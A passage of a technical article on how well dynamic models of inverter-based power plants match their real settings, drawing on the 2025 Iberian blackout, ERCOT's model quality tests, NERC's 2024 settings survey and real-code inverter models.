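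NERC and Texas RE found that plant owners near Odessa had not followed guidelines on subjects including high-speed recording and data retention. Recorders and inverters have limited memory and often overwrite old events with new ones, so an owner who hears from the grid operator weeks after a fault may find that later events, or the restart itself, have replaced the recording. The mandatory standards that followed FERC's Order 901 now address monitoring and validation.

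Gaps in the recordings can also bias the evidence. A plant with good recorders probably has an owner who pays attention to its performance. If engineers validate models mainly at such plants, the share of models that pass may be a poor estimate of the share that would pass at other plants.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout of continental Spain and Portugal at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025 shows how missing plant data can limit a reconstruction even after a very large investigation. Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. A 49-member expert panel published its final report in March 2026, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators.

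According to the slides for the panel's media briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), wind and solar plants producing 355 MW disconnected near Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several provinces one second after that. Rising voltage then disconnected more plants, and each disconnection raised the voltage further.

The panel found no single cause. Many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which ties reactive power to active power:

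$Q = P\tan\varphi$

where $\varphi$ is a fixed angle. A plant that absorbs reactive power helps to hold the voltage down. Under this rule, it absorbs less whenever its active power falls, and nothing once it trips, whatever the voltage is doing. Conventional plants did not control the voltage effectively either. Operators switched the grid's shunt reactors, which also absorb reactive power, by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Spain also allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little margin before plants disconnected. Many plants had protection settings that did not meet the requirements or the needs of the grid.

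Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel's simulations indicated larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the simulated voltages matched the measured ones. The briefing slides give no figure for that, so they support the account of the causes better than they support any particular estimate of the reserves needed.

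*The Iberian Blackout* (2025), an independent paper, reproduces the cascade with published code on the IEEE 39-bus system, a small standard test network. The simulation shows that the proposed mechanism can produce such a collapse, but the test network does not represent Spain, so the result cannot show whether models of the Spanish plants would have predicted the blackout.

The missing data are from the plants that disconnected first. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes the panel's trouble getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies, and the cause of most of the early trips was still unknown in October 2025. The final report still could not explain some of the trips because plant owners said they had no fault records for them, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*.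 For generators below 1 MW, such as household solar panels, the panel had only an estimate of the losses and one inverter company's reports of trips. Digital Substation adds that Spain had too few PMUs for the panel to fully reconstruct the oscillations that preceded the blackout.

When nobody knows why a plant tripped, a modeller can still enter the trip at the recorded time and simulate what the grid did next. BPA had to do this for the McNary generators in 1996, and its other studies indicated that the grid would have stayed stable if those units had not tripped. Such a simulation can closely test the model of the grid's response, but it can't test whether plant models would predict the trips that started the collapse, because those trips are inputs.

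## How a misconfigured Texas plant passed a model quality check

Planners can play a recording through a model only after a disturbance has happened. Before a plant connects, they rely on screening tests, which can miss a wrong setting, as they did at Plant M near Odessa. NERC and Texas RE reported that the plant lost 146 MW in the 2022 fault and that low-voltage ride-through, the mode an inverter should switch to during a voltage dip, was off in its inverters. ERCOT had initially attributed the loss to a slow ramp after the fault. Both explanations can be true, because inverters without a working ride-through mode may recover only as fast as the plant's ordinary ramp limits allow.

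ERCOT had nevertheless accepted the plant's phasor model. Phasor simulation could have reproduced this cause of tripping, unlike most of the others at Odessa.

### The standard tests

A model quality test is a set of standard simulations that a submitted model must pass before planners use it. ERCOT's *Dynamics Working Group Procedure Manual* (2026) requires the plant's owner to run the tests and submit the simulation files and plots. Most owners of inverter-based plants must run them in two programs, PSS/E for phasor simulation and PSCAD for EMT simulation. If the PSS/E model is manufacturer-specific, they must also run the tests in TSAT, the program ERCOT's operators use.

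The set-up is the same as in playback, except that the engineer chooses the voltage and frequency instead of taking them from a recording. Unless a test requires otherwise, the plant starts at full output with a voltage of 1.0 pu and almost no reactive power. Each simulation runs for at least 20 seconds. The table combines the manual's tests with the step sizes Cheng lists.

| Test | What the engineer simulates | Model errors it can expose | Model errors it can miss |
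|---|---|---|---|
| Steady start | No disturbance | Inconsistent starting values, unstable controls | Anything that matters only in a disturbance |
| Voltage steps | A 3% rise and a 3% fall | Missing voltage regulation, growing swings, trips close to normal voltage | Wrong ride-through settings, missing fast trips |
| Frequency steps | A rise and a fall of 0.3 Hz | Missing frequency response | Missing false-frequency trips |
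| Ride-through | Low-voltage and high-voltage profiles | Trips inside the required boundary, failure to recover | Ride-through that is on in the model and off at the plant |
| Weak grid | A low short-circuit ratio | Controls that become unstable on a weak grid | Interactions with neighbouring plants |
| Phase jump (EMT only) | A sudden shift in voltage angle | A trip that the model includes | A trip that the model omits |

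In the voltage-step test, ERCOT expects the plant to push its reactive power to about the limit, a power factor of 0.95, or 0.33 MVAr per megawatt of output. The manual shows two models that failed. One did not regulate voltage, and the other raised its reactive output until its terminal voltage passed 1.1 pu and then tripped.

Because the plant ends at its limit, the test reveals little about how strongly the controller reacts. If reactive output is $k$ times the voltage error, a 3% error would require $0.03k$, which exceeds the limit of 0.33 for any $k$ above 11. Models with gains of 15 and 30 would therefore end at the same output, although they might reach it at different speeds. A voltage of 0.97 pu is also far above the level at which an inverter enters ride-through, so Plant M's error would not have affected the test result.

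The frequency test is equally mild. With a droop setting of 5%, a plant changes its output by 100% of its rating for a 5% change in frequency. A step of 0.3 Hz is 0.5% of 60 Hz, so output should change by about 10% of the rating. A solar plant can raise its output when frequency falls only if it was producing less than the available sunlight allowed, so ERCOT's list includes the low-frequency test both with and without this headroom. A steady 59.7 Hz does not reproduce the brief false readings that tripped inverters at Blue Cut.

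The weak-grid test restores some of what playback leaves out. The short-circuit ratio compares the strength of the grid with the size of the plant:

$\text{SCR} = \dfrac{S_{sc}}{P_{rated}}, \qquad X \approx \dfrac{1}{\text{SCR}}$

Here $S_{sc}$ is the power that the grid could feed into a short circuit at the connection, and $X$ is the grid's reactance in per unit of the plant's rating. At a ratio of 10, a change of 0.1 pu in reactive current moves the voltage by about 0.01 pu. At a ratio of 2, the same change moves it by 0.05 pu, and the plant's controls must cope with the voltage change they caused. The test covers only one plant, so it can't show whether two plants will disturb each other.

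The ride-through test is the most relevant of these tests to Plant M. Owners of inverter-based plants submit results for two low-voltage profiles and one high-voltage profile, plus an older, easier high-voltage profile if the model trips on the first high-voltage one. They run each profile twice, once with the plant initially absorbing reactive power and once with it initially supplying reactive power. An accurate model of Plant M would have had ride-through off and would probably have failed. A model with ride-through on could pass, but it would predict the wrong behaviour in every real voltage dip.

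Leaving out a protective function has the same effect. The manual asks owners to model voltage and frequency protection, but a plant can trip for many other reasons, and leaving out a trip can only make a model look better. ERCOT requires the phase-jump test only in PSCAD. According to Hariharan (2022), in September 2022 ERCOT was drafting a rule that would require plants to ride through a 45-degree phase jump, compared with 25 degrees in IEEE 2800, the industry's performance standard for IBRs. An EMT model that trips at ten degrees, as inverters near Odessa did in 2021, would fail both requirements, but the same model without the trip could meet them.

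### Acceptable models and accurate models

The distinction can be written down. For a test disturbance $u$, let $y_m(u)$ be the model's response, $y_p(u)$ the plant's response, and $R(u)$ the range of acceptable responses. The quality test checks that

$y_m(u) \in R(u)$

The quality check tests whether the model's response to a given input is acceptable, but the grid operator needs the plant's response to be acceptable. Passing the check implies this only if the model and the plant respond similarly, and the check cannot establish that because nobody measures the plant's response. Plant M's model gave acceptable responses, but the plant did not.

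ERCOT checks a model's performance and its accuracy separately. Rose (2026), in *MOD-026-2 and ERCOT model review process*, describes the quality tests as a check on a model's quality and on whether its phasor and EMT versions agree. Other steps check whether the model matches the equipment. In parameter verification, the owner provides evidence that the model's adjustable settings match those in the field. In unit model validation, the manufacturer's EMT model must reproduce measurements of the actual hardware. Cheng stresses that unit model validation tests a type of equipment, not a site. An inverter tested with ride-through on could ride through every dip in the laboratory, and a plant like M could still be exposed because its field settings differ, so only parameter verification addresses M's error directly.

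In *IBR Modeling Update*, Quint (2022) called the industry's confusion of model quality with plant performance a "MAJOR PROBLEM". By "model quality" he mainly meant accuracy, but he reported that NERC had been told quality tests "are not supposed to check model accuracy". He argued that such tests reward developers, owners and manufacturers for models that look good but do not match the equipment.

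In one of his examples, the manufacturer had reproduced a voltage-tripping problem in its own model and fixed it by changing the control logic. It gave the developer accurate phasor and EMT models of the site, but the developer submitted a standard library model because planners approved those more easily. The explanation was "we need to start producing MWs to make money". At another site, the developer had verified models but submitted a library model with parameters translated by guesswork, because the planner's template used library models as its examples. Elsewhere, a developer knowingly replaced the manufacturer's model with a generic one that would pass, and another party wrongly believed that planners did not allow manufacturer-specific models.

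In these accounts, manufacturers supplied good models and their customers set the models aside. Quint did not name the companies, and manufacturers have an interest in telling the story that way. He also noted that manufacturers will provide whatever meets the minimum obligation. Some owners and planners, he reported, acknowledged that models did not match the equipment and that the mismatch was sometimes deliberate. The examples show that the incentive has worked as he described, but not how often.

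ERCOT's rules add to the incentive, though each has a practical purpose. ERCOT prefers standard library models when they can accurately represent the equipment. An owner who submits a manufacturer-specific model must also provide a manual with control diagrams, files for each version of the software in use, and a TSAT version with its own test results. A library model avoids much of this work, and it also lets an owner avoid submitting a more accurate manufacturer-specific model that might fail the quality tests.

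There is still a good case for tests that don't check accuracy. Owners must submit models before the plant is built, when there are no measurements to compare them with. A model that cannot hold a steady state at the start of a simulation can spoil a study of the whole region, and one that fails the ride-through test may also reveal a bad design while it is still easy to change. The tests do harm when planners treat a pass as evidence of how the plant will behave, or when owners learn to adjust the model instead of the design.

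### How settings change between study and operation

A plant in Texas goes through a full interconnection study, then a quarterly stability assessment in which ERCOT checks the plants due to connect soon, then energization and commissioning. Settings can end up wrong at each stage, even if everyone is honest.

The first loss often concerns the plant controller. At solar and battery plants, the controller commonly comes from a different company than the inverters, and the developer may not have chosen a supplier when the study begins. Rose says that developers sometimes submit an idealised controller model for the study. After they buy a real controller, they find from its model that the plant cannot pass the quality tests. By then, the study has assessed a plant that the developer will not build.

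Plant controls may change a second time during commissioning, when technicians must show that the plant regulates voltage and responds to frequency. If it struggles, they sometimes retune the controls heavily. According to Rose, this can make the updated model fail the quality tests, which use different scenarios, and ERCOT then rejects it. He advises owners to simulate the commissioning tests during planning, which few developers do that early. A plant with its ride-through switched off could probably still pass the commissioning tests, because voltage regulation and frequency response are functions for ordinary operation.

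Finally, poor records can make a model wrong. Rose reports that engineers and manufacturers sometimes disagree about which settings are the latest, and owners then submit incorrect models. He tells owners not to rely on the manufacturer to know what is running at the plant, especially after tuning or where another company supplied the plant controller. ERCOT makes owners responsible for model validation, quality tests and verification, according to Wang's *ERCOT PSCAD Study Experiences*. That is reasonable, since only the owner has contracts with every company involved. But NERC (2025) reports that several large owners it surveyed in 2024 had trouble obtaining even basic settings for their plant controllers.

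### What a check at commissioning would compare

Quint recommended commissioning steps devoted to the model, documents proving the as-built settings, version control, and signed statements from both the manufacturer and the owner. He also wanted a "true-up", in which the planner replaces the model it studied with one that represents the finished plant.

An engineer would compare three records: the settings in the model that the planner studied, the settings that the manufacturer specified for the site, and the settings read from the inverters, plant controller and relays after the last adjustment. For Plant M, the decisive setting might have been on in the first two records and off in the third, although nobody has published the first two. The first record shows what the planner assumed, and the third shows the settings the plant will use on the grid. The second helps to tell whether the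 model or the equipment is wrong.

The comparison takes some skill because inverter menus and library models use different names and structures. One parameter in a library model may correspond to several inverter settings, or to none. The guesswork in Quint's second example came from translating between the two. NERC asks owners to supply a report comparing a plant's models, which would help expose such errors.

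If the settings differ, the engineer can change the inverters to match the study or correct the model to match the plant. If the model is corrected, the planner must repeat the study, because the grid may not tolerate the plant as built. Texas RE listed a similar step among the priorities of ERCOT's task force in July 2022, saying that the models of plants that had performed badly should show their actual performance, whether or not the owner had fixed the problem.

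A plant may also feed the grid before ERCOT receives its final models and verification report, which are due within 30 days of its approval for commercial operation. According to Quint's figures, 3,010 MW of Texas solar capacity was in commissioning at the time of the 2022 fault, in addition to 8,660 MW already in service.

### ERCOT's rules since 2021

ERCOT has collected EMT models of inverter-based plants since 2015. In February 2021, three months before the first Odessa fault, it approved a rule that added requirements for EMT models, parameter verification and hardware tests. ERCOT's *Dynamics Working Group Procedure Manual* (2020) had a guideline for quality tests but no section on unit model validation. The number of tests has grown, and the guideline went from about 20 pages in the 2025 edition to about 29 in the edition that ERCOT's stakeholders approved in July 2026, which has separate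 tests for batteries that provide advanced grid support.

The rules now also cover changes to running plants. The owner of an inverter-based plant must ask ERCOT before adjusting any field setting that affects the plant's dynamic response, and ERCOT and the transmission company decide whether the change needs a study. Owners must send updated models and a verification report within 30 days of a change. Another submission is due 12 to 24 months after commissioning and every ten years after that. Under these rules, the K-factor repair made after the 2021 fault would have needed ERCOT's approval first.

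The 2026 manual allows ERCOT and transmission companies to reject a model that appears not to match field equipment. Rose's August 2026 list of the five main reasons for rejection does not include such mismatches. The five are missing ride-through profiles, units grouped differently from their registration, missing software files, a missing template, and disagreement between the versions of a model in different programs. Rose gives no pass rate or count for any of them. Mismatches with the field are more likely absent from the list because reviewers seldom find them than because they are rare, given how often submitted models disagreed with installed settings in NERC's 2024 survey. Agreement between programs does not rule out a mismatch, because a phasor model and an EMT model can share the same wrong setting.

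ERCOT is proposing a stricter sequence of checks for data centres and other large computing loads, some of which also disconnect during ordinary faults. *ERCOT Large Load Modeling Requirements and Model Quality Test* (Kang, 2026) describes the draft, which was still under review in June 2026. ERCOT would compare the studied data with the as-built data before such a load first draws power, and the customer would attest that the as-built data match the field settings. Kang adds that passing the quality tests does not establish that the load will meet its operating requirements.

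### Requirements outside Texas

FERC's Order No. 2023, on connecting new generators, and NERC's guidance call for both a standard library model and a manufacturer-specific model. NERC's report on the 2024 survey found that only a small percentage of plants had submitted both, so planners could not compare the two models for the other plants.

In the same survey, NERC asked planners 15 questions. It asked whether they checked EMT models against their published requirements, used the models in connection studies, and required reports comparing every type of model with the actual equipment. It asked planners who required such reports whether they had a numerical measure of accuracy. Two questions covered whether planners had the tools and staff for EMT analysis and for manufacturer-specific models. NERC concluded from the results that the requirements for connecting plants were insufficient,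 and it again favoured changes to FERC's standard connection agreements.

NERC could not tell from the survey which planners' checks worked best because it had not asked for enough information to link each plant to its planner. It compared owners' models with the shared models of whole interconnections instead. Linking owners' answers to planners' answers would have shown whether planners who demanded comparison reports, or had EMT specialists on staff, held more accurate models than the rest.

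## Installed settings compared with submitted models in NERC's 2024 survey

In its Level 2 alert of June 2024, NERC asked registered owners of solar, wind, battery and hybrid plants for the settings installed in their plants and the parameters of the models they had submitted, so that it could compare the two. Owners had to complete one worksheet for each plant. The year before, only owners of solar plants had to send in data, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues Public Report* (2023).

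Owners had to reply to the alert and list their protection settings, control modes, reactive power capability and model parameters, but they faced no penalty for ignoring its eight recommendations. NERC extended the deadline from 2 September to 1 November because few worksheets were arriving. It published the results in April 2025.

### Four records of one setting

For 150 plants, NERC compared four records that should contain the same value: the field setting the owner reported, the corresponding model parameter the owner entered in the worksheet, the model file the owner attached, and the interconnection-wide case (the shared model that planners use to simulate a whole grid). The table shows how often pairs of these records agreed.

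| Setting | Field and interconnection-wide case | Field and owner's model file | Owner's typed value and model file | Owner's model file and interconnection-wide case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 87% | 96% | 84% |
| Down-droop gain | 30% | 40% | 69% | 45% |
| Up-droop gain | 46% | 41% | 69% | 70% |
| Low-frequency deadband | 35% | 42% | 54% | 68% |
| High-frequency deadband | 33% | 40% | 51% | 70% |
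| Low-voltage mode threshold | 27% | 38% | 93% | 69% |
| High-voltage mode threshold | 37% | 52% | 95% | 66% |

The first setting determines whether the plant adjusts its power when the grid's frequency drifts. The records mostly match, but the setting has only two options, so two unrelated records would often match by chance.

The next four settings determine the size of the adjustment. The deadband is the range around 60 Hz in which the plant does nothing. Outside it, the droop gain sets how much power changes for a given change in frequency. When frequency $f$ is high, the change in output, as a fraction of the plant's rating, is

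$\Delta P = -K_{dn}\left(\dfrac{f - 60}{60} - d\right)$

where $K_{dn}$ is the down-droop gain and $d$ is the deadband as a fraction of 60 Hz. Suppose the frequency rises to 60.3 Hz and the deadband is 0.036 Hz. A plant with a gain of 20 cuts its output by 8.8% of its rating, while a model with a gain of 33 shows a cut of 14.5%. The up-droop gain and the low-frequency deadband do the same job when frequency falls. They matter less for a solar plant at full output than for a battery.

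The last two settings are the voltages at which an inverter switches from normal operation to ride-through mode. In this mode it typically freezes its slower controls, injects extra reactive current and divides its limited current differently between active and reactive power. The low-voltage threshold had the worst agreement in the survey. The field setting differed from the value in the interconnection-wide case in 73% of the comparisons.

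### What a wrong low-voltage threshold does to a simulated fault

Suppose a plant enters ride-through mode at 0.8 pu, but its model does so at 0.9 pu. A distant three-cycle fault would lower the plant's voltage to 0.85 pu if the plant did not respond. The real inverters stay in normal operation, and the plant controller is too slow to raise the voltage during the fault, so the voltage stays at about 0.85 pu.

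The simulated plant enters ride-through mode. With a K-factor of 2 and a grid reactance of 0.2 pu, its reactive current raises the voltage, and a higher voltage in turn reduces the current:

$V = 0.85 + 0.2 \times 2(1 - V), \qquad \text{so} \qquad V \approx 0.89$

A neighbouring plant that stops injecting current below 0.87 pu would therefore keep running in the simulation but drop out on the real grid. If the model's threshold were too low instead, the simulated voltage would be lower than the real voltage. The simulation could also overstate active power during the dip, because many real inverters prioritise reactive current once the voltage falls below their threshold.

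The error affects only plants where the voltage falls between the modeled and installed thresholds. Voltage is below both thresholds close to the fault and above both far away. The area in between can be large when the thresholds are close to normal voltage, because a fault on a high-voltage line lowers the voltage slightly across a wide region. In WECC's simulations after Blue Cut, raising the momentary cessation threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 pu caused another 1,777 MW of solar output to stop.

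With momentary cessation, the voltage threshold also determines whether plants resume injecting current after a fault. *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability* describes a simulation in which every large solar plant in the western grid stopped injecting current below 0.9 pu. One fault in northern California caused about 7,000 MW to stop. The voltage there stayed below 0.9 pu after the fault cleared, so the nearby inverters stayed off, and without their support the voltage collapsed along a major transmission corridor within a couple of seconds. The engineers chose uniform settings to show the danger and did not claim that the real grid was in this condition. If the models had used a threshold of 0.7 pu, the simulated plants would have resumed as soon as the voltage passed that level, and the study might have missed the collapse.

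### Where the agreement breaks down

For the low-voltage threshold, most of the disagreement between field settings and the interconnection-wide case comes from the model files that owners submit. Those files matched the reported field setting in only 38% of comparisons, and the interconnection-wide case matched the owner's file in 69%. If the two kinds of mismatch were independent, the case would match the field setting in about 26% of comparisons (0.38 × 0.69), close to the 27% that NERC found. Even if planners copied every owner's file perfectly into the case, agreement would rise only to 38%.

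The way owners acquire their models helps explain this. According to the same paper on model verification, a developer usually hands over the model from the interconnection study along with the plant, and often no other model exists. If technicians retuned the plant during commissioning, the owner starts with a model of an earlier design.

According to MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficincies*, a summary of the survey, owners submitted models with default parameters, outdated templates and no site-specific protection logic. NERC's report does not mention this cause, and MRO gives no count. Default values would fit the pattern for the voltage thresholds, though. The owner's typed value and model file nearly always agreed with each other, as two copies of the same default would, and usually disagreed with the installed setting.

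### How much weight the percentages can bear

Some of the mismatches are probably differences in notation. Engineers often state droop as a percentage, but the library model uses its reciprocal, gain, so a 5% droop is the same setting as a gain of 20. A deadband of 0.036 Hz can also be written as 0.0006, a fraction of 60 Hz. NERC does not explain whether it converted such values or how close two numbers had to be to count as a match.

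The owner's typed value and model file should describe the same model, so comparing them gives a rough measure of this noise. They agreed only 51% to 54% of the time for the deadbands and 69% for the droop gains. Errors in notation, typing or file versions must therefore be common in the frequency data, and its low agreement with the field settings is weak evidence about how the plants behave. For the voltage thresholds, the two records agreed 93% and 95% of the time, yet agreement with the field settings was as low as for the frequency settings. Careless reporting of the model can explain little of the mismatch between the voltage records and the field.

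The field and model thresholds may not refer to quite the same voltage. An inverter may apply its threshold to each phase separately, while the phasor model applies it to the balanced part of the voltage, so an engineer could reasonably choose a different number in the model to compensate. NERC also counted only whether values matched, although a difference of 0.01 pu would hardly affect a study and a difference of 0.3 pu could change its result. Nobody can therefore convert these percentages into megawatts at risk.

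NERC also did not test which record was right. It did not read settings from any inverters, and several owners relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the worksheet, so some of the "field" values may have come from design documents. All four records could have been wrong even where they agreed.

The sample probably makes the whole fleet look better than it is. Owners with the poorest records were the least likely to send usable data, even after NERC extended the deadline, and the alert did not require owners of smaller plants to answer. In NERC's *Industry Webinar*, staff estimated that its alert process had covered only about half of the large-scale solar capacity in the West, because plants below 75 MVA fell outside the definition. They said the settings of the other half were unknown.

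These weaknesses make the exact figures unreliable, but they are not enough to explain the poor agreement. Agreement on the low-voltage threshold was 27%, and raising it to 90% would require more than four-fifths of the mismatches to be harmless. NERC was confident that the results showed a significant breakdown in how well the models represented installed settings.

### Protection tighter than the equipment needs

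NERC also asked whether owners had based their protection settings on the most the inverter could withstand. About two-thirds of the settings were tighter than that. Owners may need some margin to protect equipment or people, and NERC did not measure how much of the gap was justified. Still, the result fits earlier findings that some owners had copied the PRC-024 boundary into their inverters.

As a result, a model that uses the hardware limits from a manufacturer's data sheet will ride through faults that trip the plant. The paper on model verification warns against entering the PRC-024 curve as the trip setting instead. The model should use the settings actually entered at the plant, which the owners should have been able to look up.

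Many owners could not provide the requested information, as in the 2023 survey, and owners reported spending considerable time collecting it, often with outside help. The five largest equipment manufacturers accounted for 83.1% of the capacity in the survey, so a few suppliers could make records much easier to obtain by giving customers a simple way to export every setting from an inverter.

Plants also left reactive power capability unused. About 20% limited reactive power to a power factor of 0.95 at every level of output, so their reactive limit falls with their active power. At half output, such a plant can supply only about 0.16 pu of reactive power, while an inverter with a total capacity of 1 pu could in principle supply $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2}$, or 0.87 pu. NERC noted that most modern solar inverters can exceed this limit, which the owners had imposed in settings.

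### The models sent after the 2018 alert

NERC had already asked solar owners, in its 2018 alert, for models that matched their plants. According to the paper on model verification, which NERC engineers co-wrote, most planners said the models they received were unusable because of errors or deficiencies. Some owners sent obsolete model types or wrong parameters. Other models could not hold a steady state even with no disturbance. By September 2019, CAISO had accepted only 6 of the first 109 models. The paper says 95 needed correction and does not account for the other eight.

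Most owners told NERC that they could eliminate momentary cessation or improve its settings. But in the following months they supplied almost no models of the proposed changes, and NERC could not tell whether they had made the changes.

Quint, in *BPS-Connected Inverter-Based Resource Modeling*, counted 218 solar models in the western grid's shared case that used the REEC_B version of the electrical control block and 56 that used REEC_A. REEC_B lacks the table of voltages and current limits that engineers can use to approximate momentary cessation, so they could not enter the right threshold in about four in five of these models until someone replaced the block.

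Replacing REEC_B with REEC_A could introduce a new error. WECC's *Converting REEC_B to REEC_A for Solar PV Generators* explains that REEC_B always has its extra reactive current switched on, whereas REEC_A switches it on only when the voltage crosses one of the two mode thresholds. If an engineer had set the thresholds in the old model so that the voltage could never cross them, copying them unchanged would leave the new model with no reactive support during a fault. WECC therefore calls for a thorough review of such models.

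The 2018 and 2024 results do not form a trend, because in 2018 planners judged whether models were usable, and in 2024 NERC checked whether individual numbers matched the installed settings. A model can start cleanly, use the current block and pass every usability test with a wrong threshold. Such models were still common six years after the first request for accurate ones.

### Firmware changes that leave the settings alone

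A model can match all of a plant's settings and still misrepresent the plant, because the same settings can produce different behaviour under different firmware, the software inside the inverter. For example, a firmware update might switch an inverter from averaging voltage over a full cycle to using individual samples. A trip threshold of 1.2 pu would stay the same, but a one-millisecond spike could now trip the inverter. The threshold would still count as a match in NERC's comparison, and the items NERC lists from the worksheet do not include the firmware version.

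An update can also make an inaccurate model more accurate by accident. In 2016, planners' models did not include inverters tripping on false frequency readings. After Blue Cut, the manufacturer added a delay to its inverters, and the omission mattered much less, although nobody had changed the models.

Britain's power cut of 9 August 2019 also involved control software. After lightning struck a transmission line, the Hornsea One offshore wind farm lost 737 MW when its controls became unstable, and its owner, Ørsted, later updated the turbines' software. A recording from that day can be used to test a model of the old software, but not a model of the updated turbines. An engineer who tuned the new model to match the recording would build the repaired fault back into it.

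In the 2024 alert, NERC recommended that owners report firmware and software changes that affect performance, and that planners study these changes before installation. This requires an updated model from the manufacturer for each change, because an owner cannot tell from a list of settings what the new code does.

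## Proprietary models and simulation with the inverter's own code

Only the manufacturer knows exactly what an inverter's firmware does, and manufacturers usually supply their models as closed files. A more accurate model contains more of the control design, so manufacturers have the most reason to protect the models that could best predict a trip.

### What a closed model hides

Software accounts for much of the difference between one inverter and another, and a competitor with the control code could copy years of development. Darii, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Enhancing Offshore Wind Simulations* that protecting this intellectual property is essential to competition and often makes it impractical to share detailed models.

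An engineer can connect a closed model to a simulated grid, apply any voltage, record the resulting current, and change the settings the manufacturer has exposed. The engineer cannot read the model's equations, see which protective functions it contains, or add new ones to its code. The engineer can attach a relay model outside the closed model, but this helps only with a trip the engineer already knows about.

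Engineers can still learn a lot by experiment. Suppose they want to find the phase jump at which a closed model trips, somewhere between 0 and 64 degrees. Halving the range with each simulation narrows it to one degree in six runs. But the threshold may also depend on the depth of the dip, its duration and the plant's output, and testing ten values of each would take 6,000 runs. Even then, they can't find the phase-jump setting if overcurrent protection always trips the model first, though they could look it up if they had the source code.

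Plant U had the smallest loss in ERCOT's list for Odessa. According to ERCOT (2022), 7 of its 79 inverters tripped on overcurrent in their transistors, and nobody had found a correlation with the frequency or voltage disturbance. The owner was still investigating with the manufacturer. NERC and Texas RE later reported that the manufacturer at what appears to be the same plant would not share its protection logic. Without that logic, the owner could not work out why the other 72 inverters had stayed on, or whether a slightly different fault would trip them.

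Owners depend on manufacturers even when they know which function acted. Plant B's inverters tripped because the voltage angle had moved more than 15 degrees from its expected value. The owner had to ask the manufacturer whether the setting could be changed or was needed to protect the inverters.

Non-disclosure agreements also limit who may hold a model, as western planners found in the early 2000s. A neighbouring utility may be unable to get a plant's model even if a fault on its own lines could trip the plant. EMTHub's *IEEE P3743 Introduction*, part of the documentation for a set of EMT modelling tools, describes the sharing of network and plant models as "presently an ad hoc process". It proposes a curated repository with compiled control code, plant components, parameter sets and version records. The repository would make it easier to find the right version of a model, but planners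 would still need the manufacturers' permission to share it.

### How a real-code model runs

A real-code model lets a manufacturer share a model of how an inverter behaves without revealing its design. The manufacturer takes the inverter's control source code, usually written in C, and adds a wrapper, a thin layer of code that defines the inputs, outputs and settings. It then compiles both into a library, a file of machine code that a simulation program can call. Engineers often refer to these files as DLLs, after the Windows format (dynamic link library).

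In a real inverter, the control code runs at fixed intervals, and the simulation program calls the library at the same intervals. At sampling instant $k$, the code calculates

$u_k = g(x_k, y_k, p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, y_k, p)$

Here $y_k$ contains the measured voltages and currents, and $p$ contains the settings. The stored values $x_k$ include the PLL's angle estimate and the timers of the protective functions. The output $u_k$ is the voltage that the inverter should produce, or a command to stop. The program holds $u_k$ until the next sampling instant and meanwhile solves the equations of the simulated circuit, such as

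$L\,\dfrac{di}{dt} = v_{inv} - v_{grid} - Ri$

where $v_{inv}$ is the voltage that the simulated transistors produce from $u_k$, and $L$ and $R$ are the inductance and resistance between the inverter and the grid. The resulting current $i$ becomes part of the next measurement, $y_{k+1}$.

If the controller samples every 100 microseconds and the circuit simulation uses steps of 10 microseconds, the program solves the circuit ten times for each call to the library. A voltage spike of 1.3 milliseconds, like the one in the Canyon 2 fire disturbance, would last for about 13 calls. If the real inverter compares individual samples with a limit, the simulated one does too. The compiled code would also include the measurement window that caused the false 57 Hz readings at Blue Cut, so a modeller would not need to know that the window mattered.

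Most libraries stop at $u_k$, and the simulation program turns it into transistor pulses. Darii and colleagues also put the pulse logic of an offshore wind turbine into the library, which makes the timing harder. The inverter switches a transistor when a fast repeating signal $c$, the carrier, crosses the target signal $m$. The crossing usually falls between two time steps, so the library estimates how long ago it happened:

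$\delta t = \dfrac{d(t)}{d(t) - d(t - \Delta t)}\,\Delta t, \qquad d = c - m$

If $d$ rises from −0.3 to 0.1 during a step, it crossed zero a quarter of a step before the step ended. One test used a 2,500 Hz carrier and a time step of 3.125 microseconds. A pulse that started a full step late would be off by 0.8% of the carrier's period, compared with 2.5% at a step of 10 microseconds.

The team then put the library into the manufacturer's complete turbine model and simulated a three-phase fault. Active power, reactive power and voltage were indistinguishable from those of the original model. Some pulses shifted by one time step, mainly when the controls changed mode or limited the current.

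Grid operators require models that work at several step sizes, so the team also ran the library unchanged at 10 microseconds. The power at the grid connection still matched almost exactly, but the dc chopper, a circuit that burns off surplus energy from the dc bus in a resistor, switched in a different pattern. A model could therefore match the power at the connection and still wrongly predict a trip that depends on dc voltage. These tests all compared one simulation with another, so they support the conversion into a library but provide no evidence that the original model behaves like the turbine.

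### The common interface

A library has usually worked only with the simulation program the manufacturer prepared it for. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, and IEEE, the engineering society behind IEEE 2800, formed a joint group to fix this. CIGRE's *Proposal for the Creation of a New Working Group* cited the inaccuracy of generic models as a reason for the work. The group has more than 100 members, including manufacturers, software developers and users, according to CIGRE's *Guidelines for use of real-code in EMT models* (2025).

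Their interface fixes the order in which the program and the library exchange data. The program first reads a description of the model, including its version, inputs, outputs, settings, default values and sampling step. It checks the settings, calculates starting values, and then calls the control code at each sampling instant. The program keeps the stored values $x_k$ separately for each copy of the model, so an engineer can run many copies of the same inverter without mixing up their data, or save a simulation partway through and restart it from there. The source code stays hidden, and the manufacturer does not have to recompile the library for every new version of the program.

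IEEE is working on a formal standard based on the interface. *EMT modelling and simulation of grid following converters in Modelica* (2026) found that adoption is still limited, with support mainly in a small set of commercial EMT programs. The paper applied the interface in Modelica, an open modelling language.

The interface covers only control and protection, so users have to model the transformers, cables and dc equipment separately. In the answers published by ESIG in 2022, Quint said he was not aware of a similar effort to describe a whole plant in a form independent of the simulation program.

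### Comparisons with recordings and hardware

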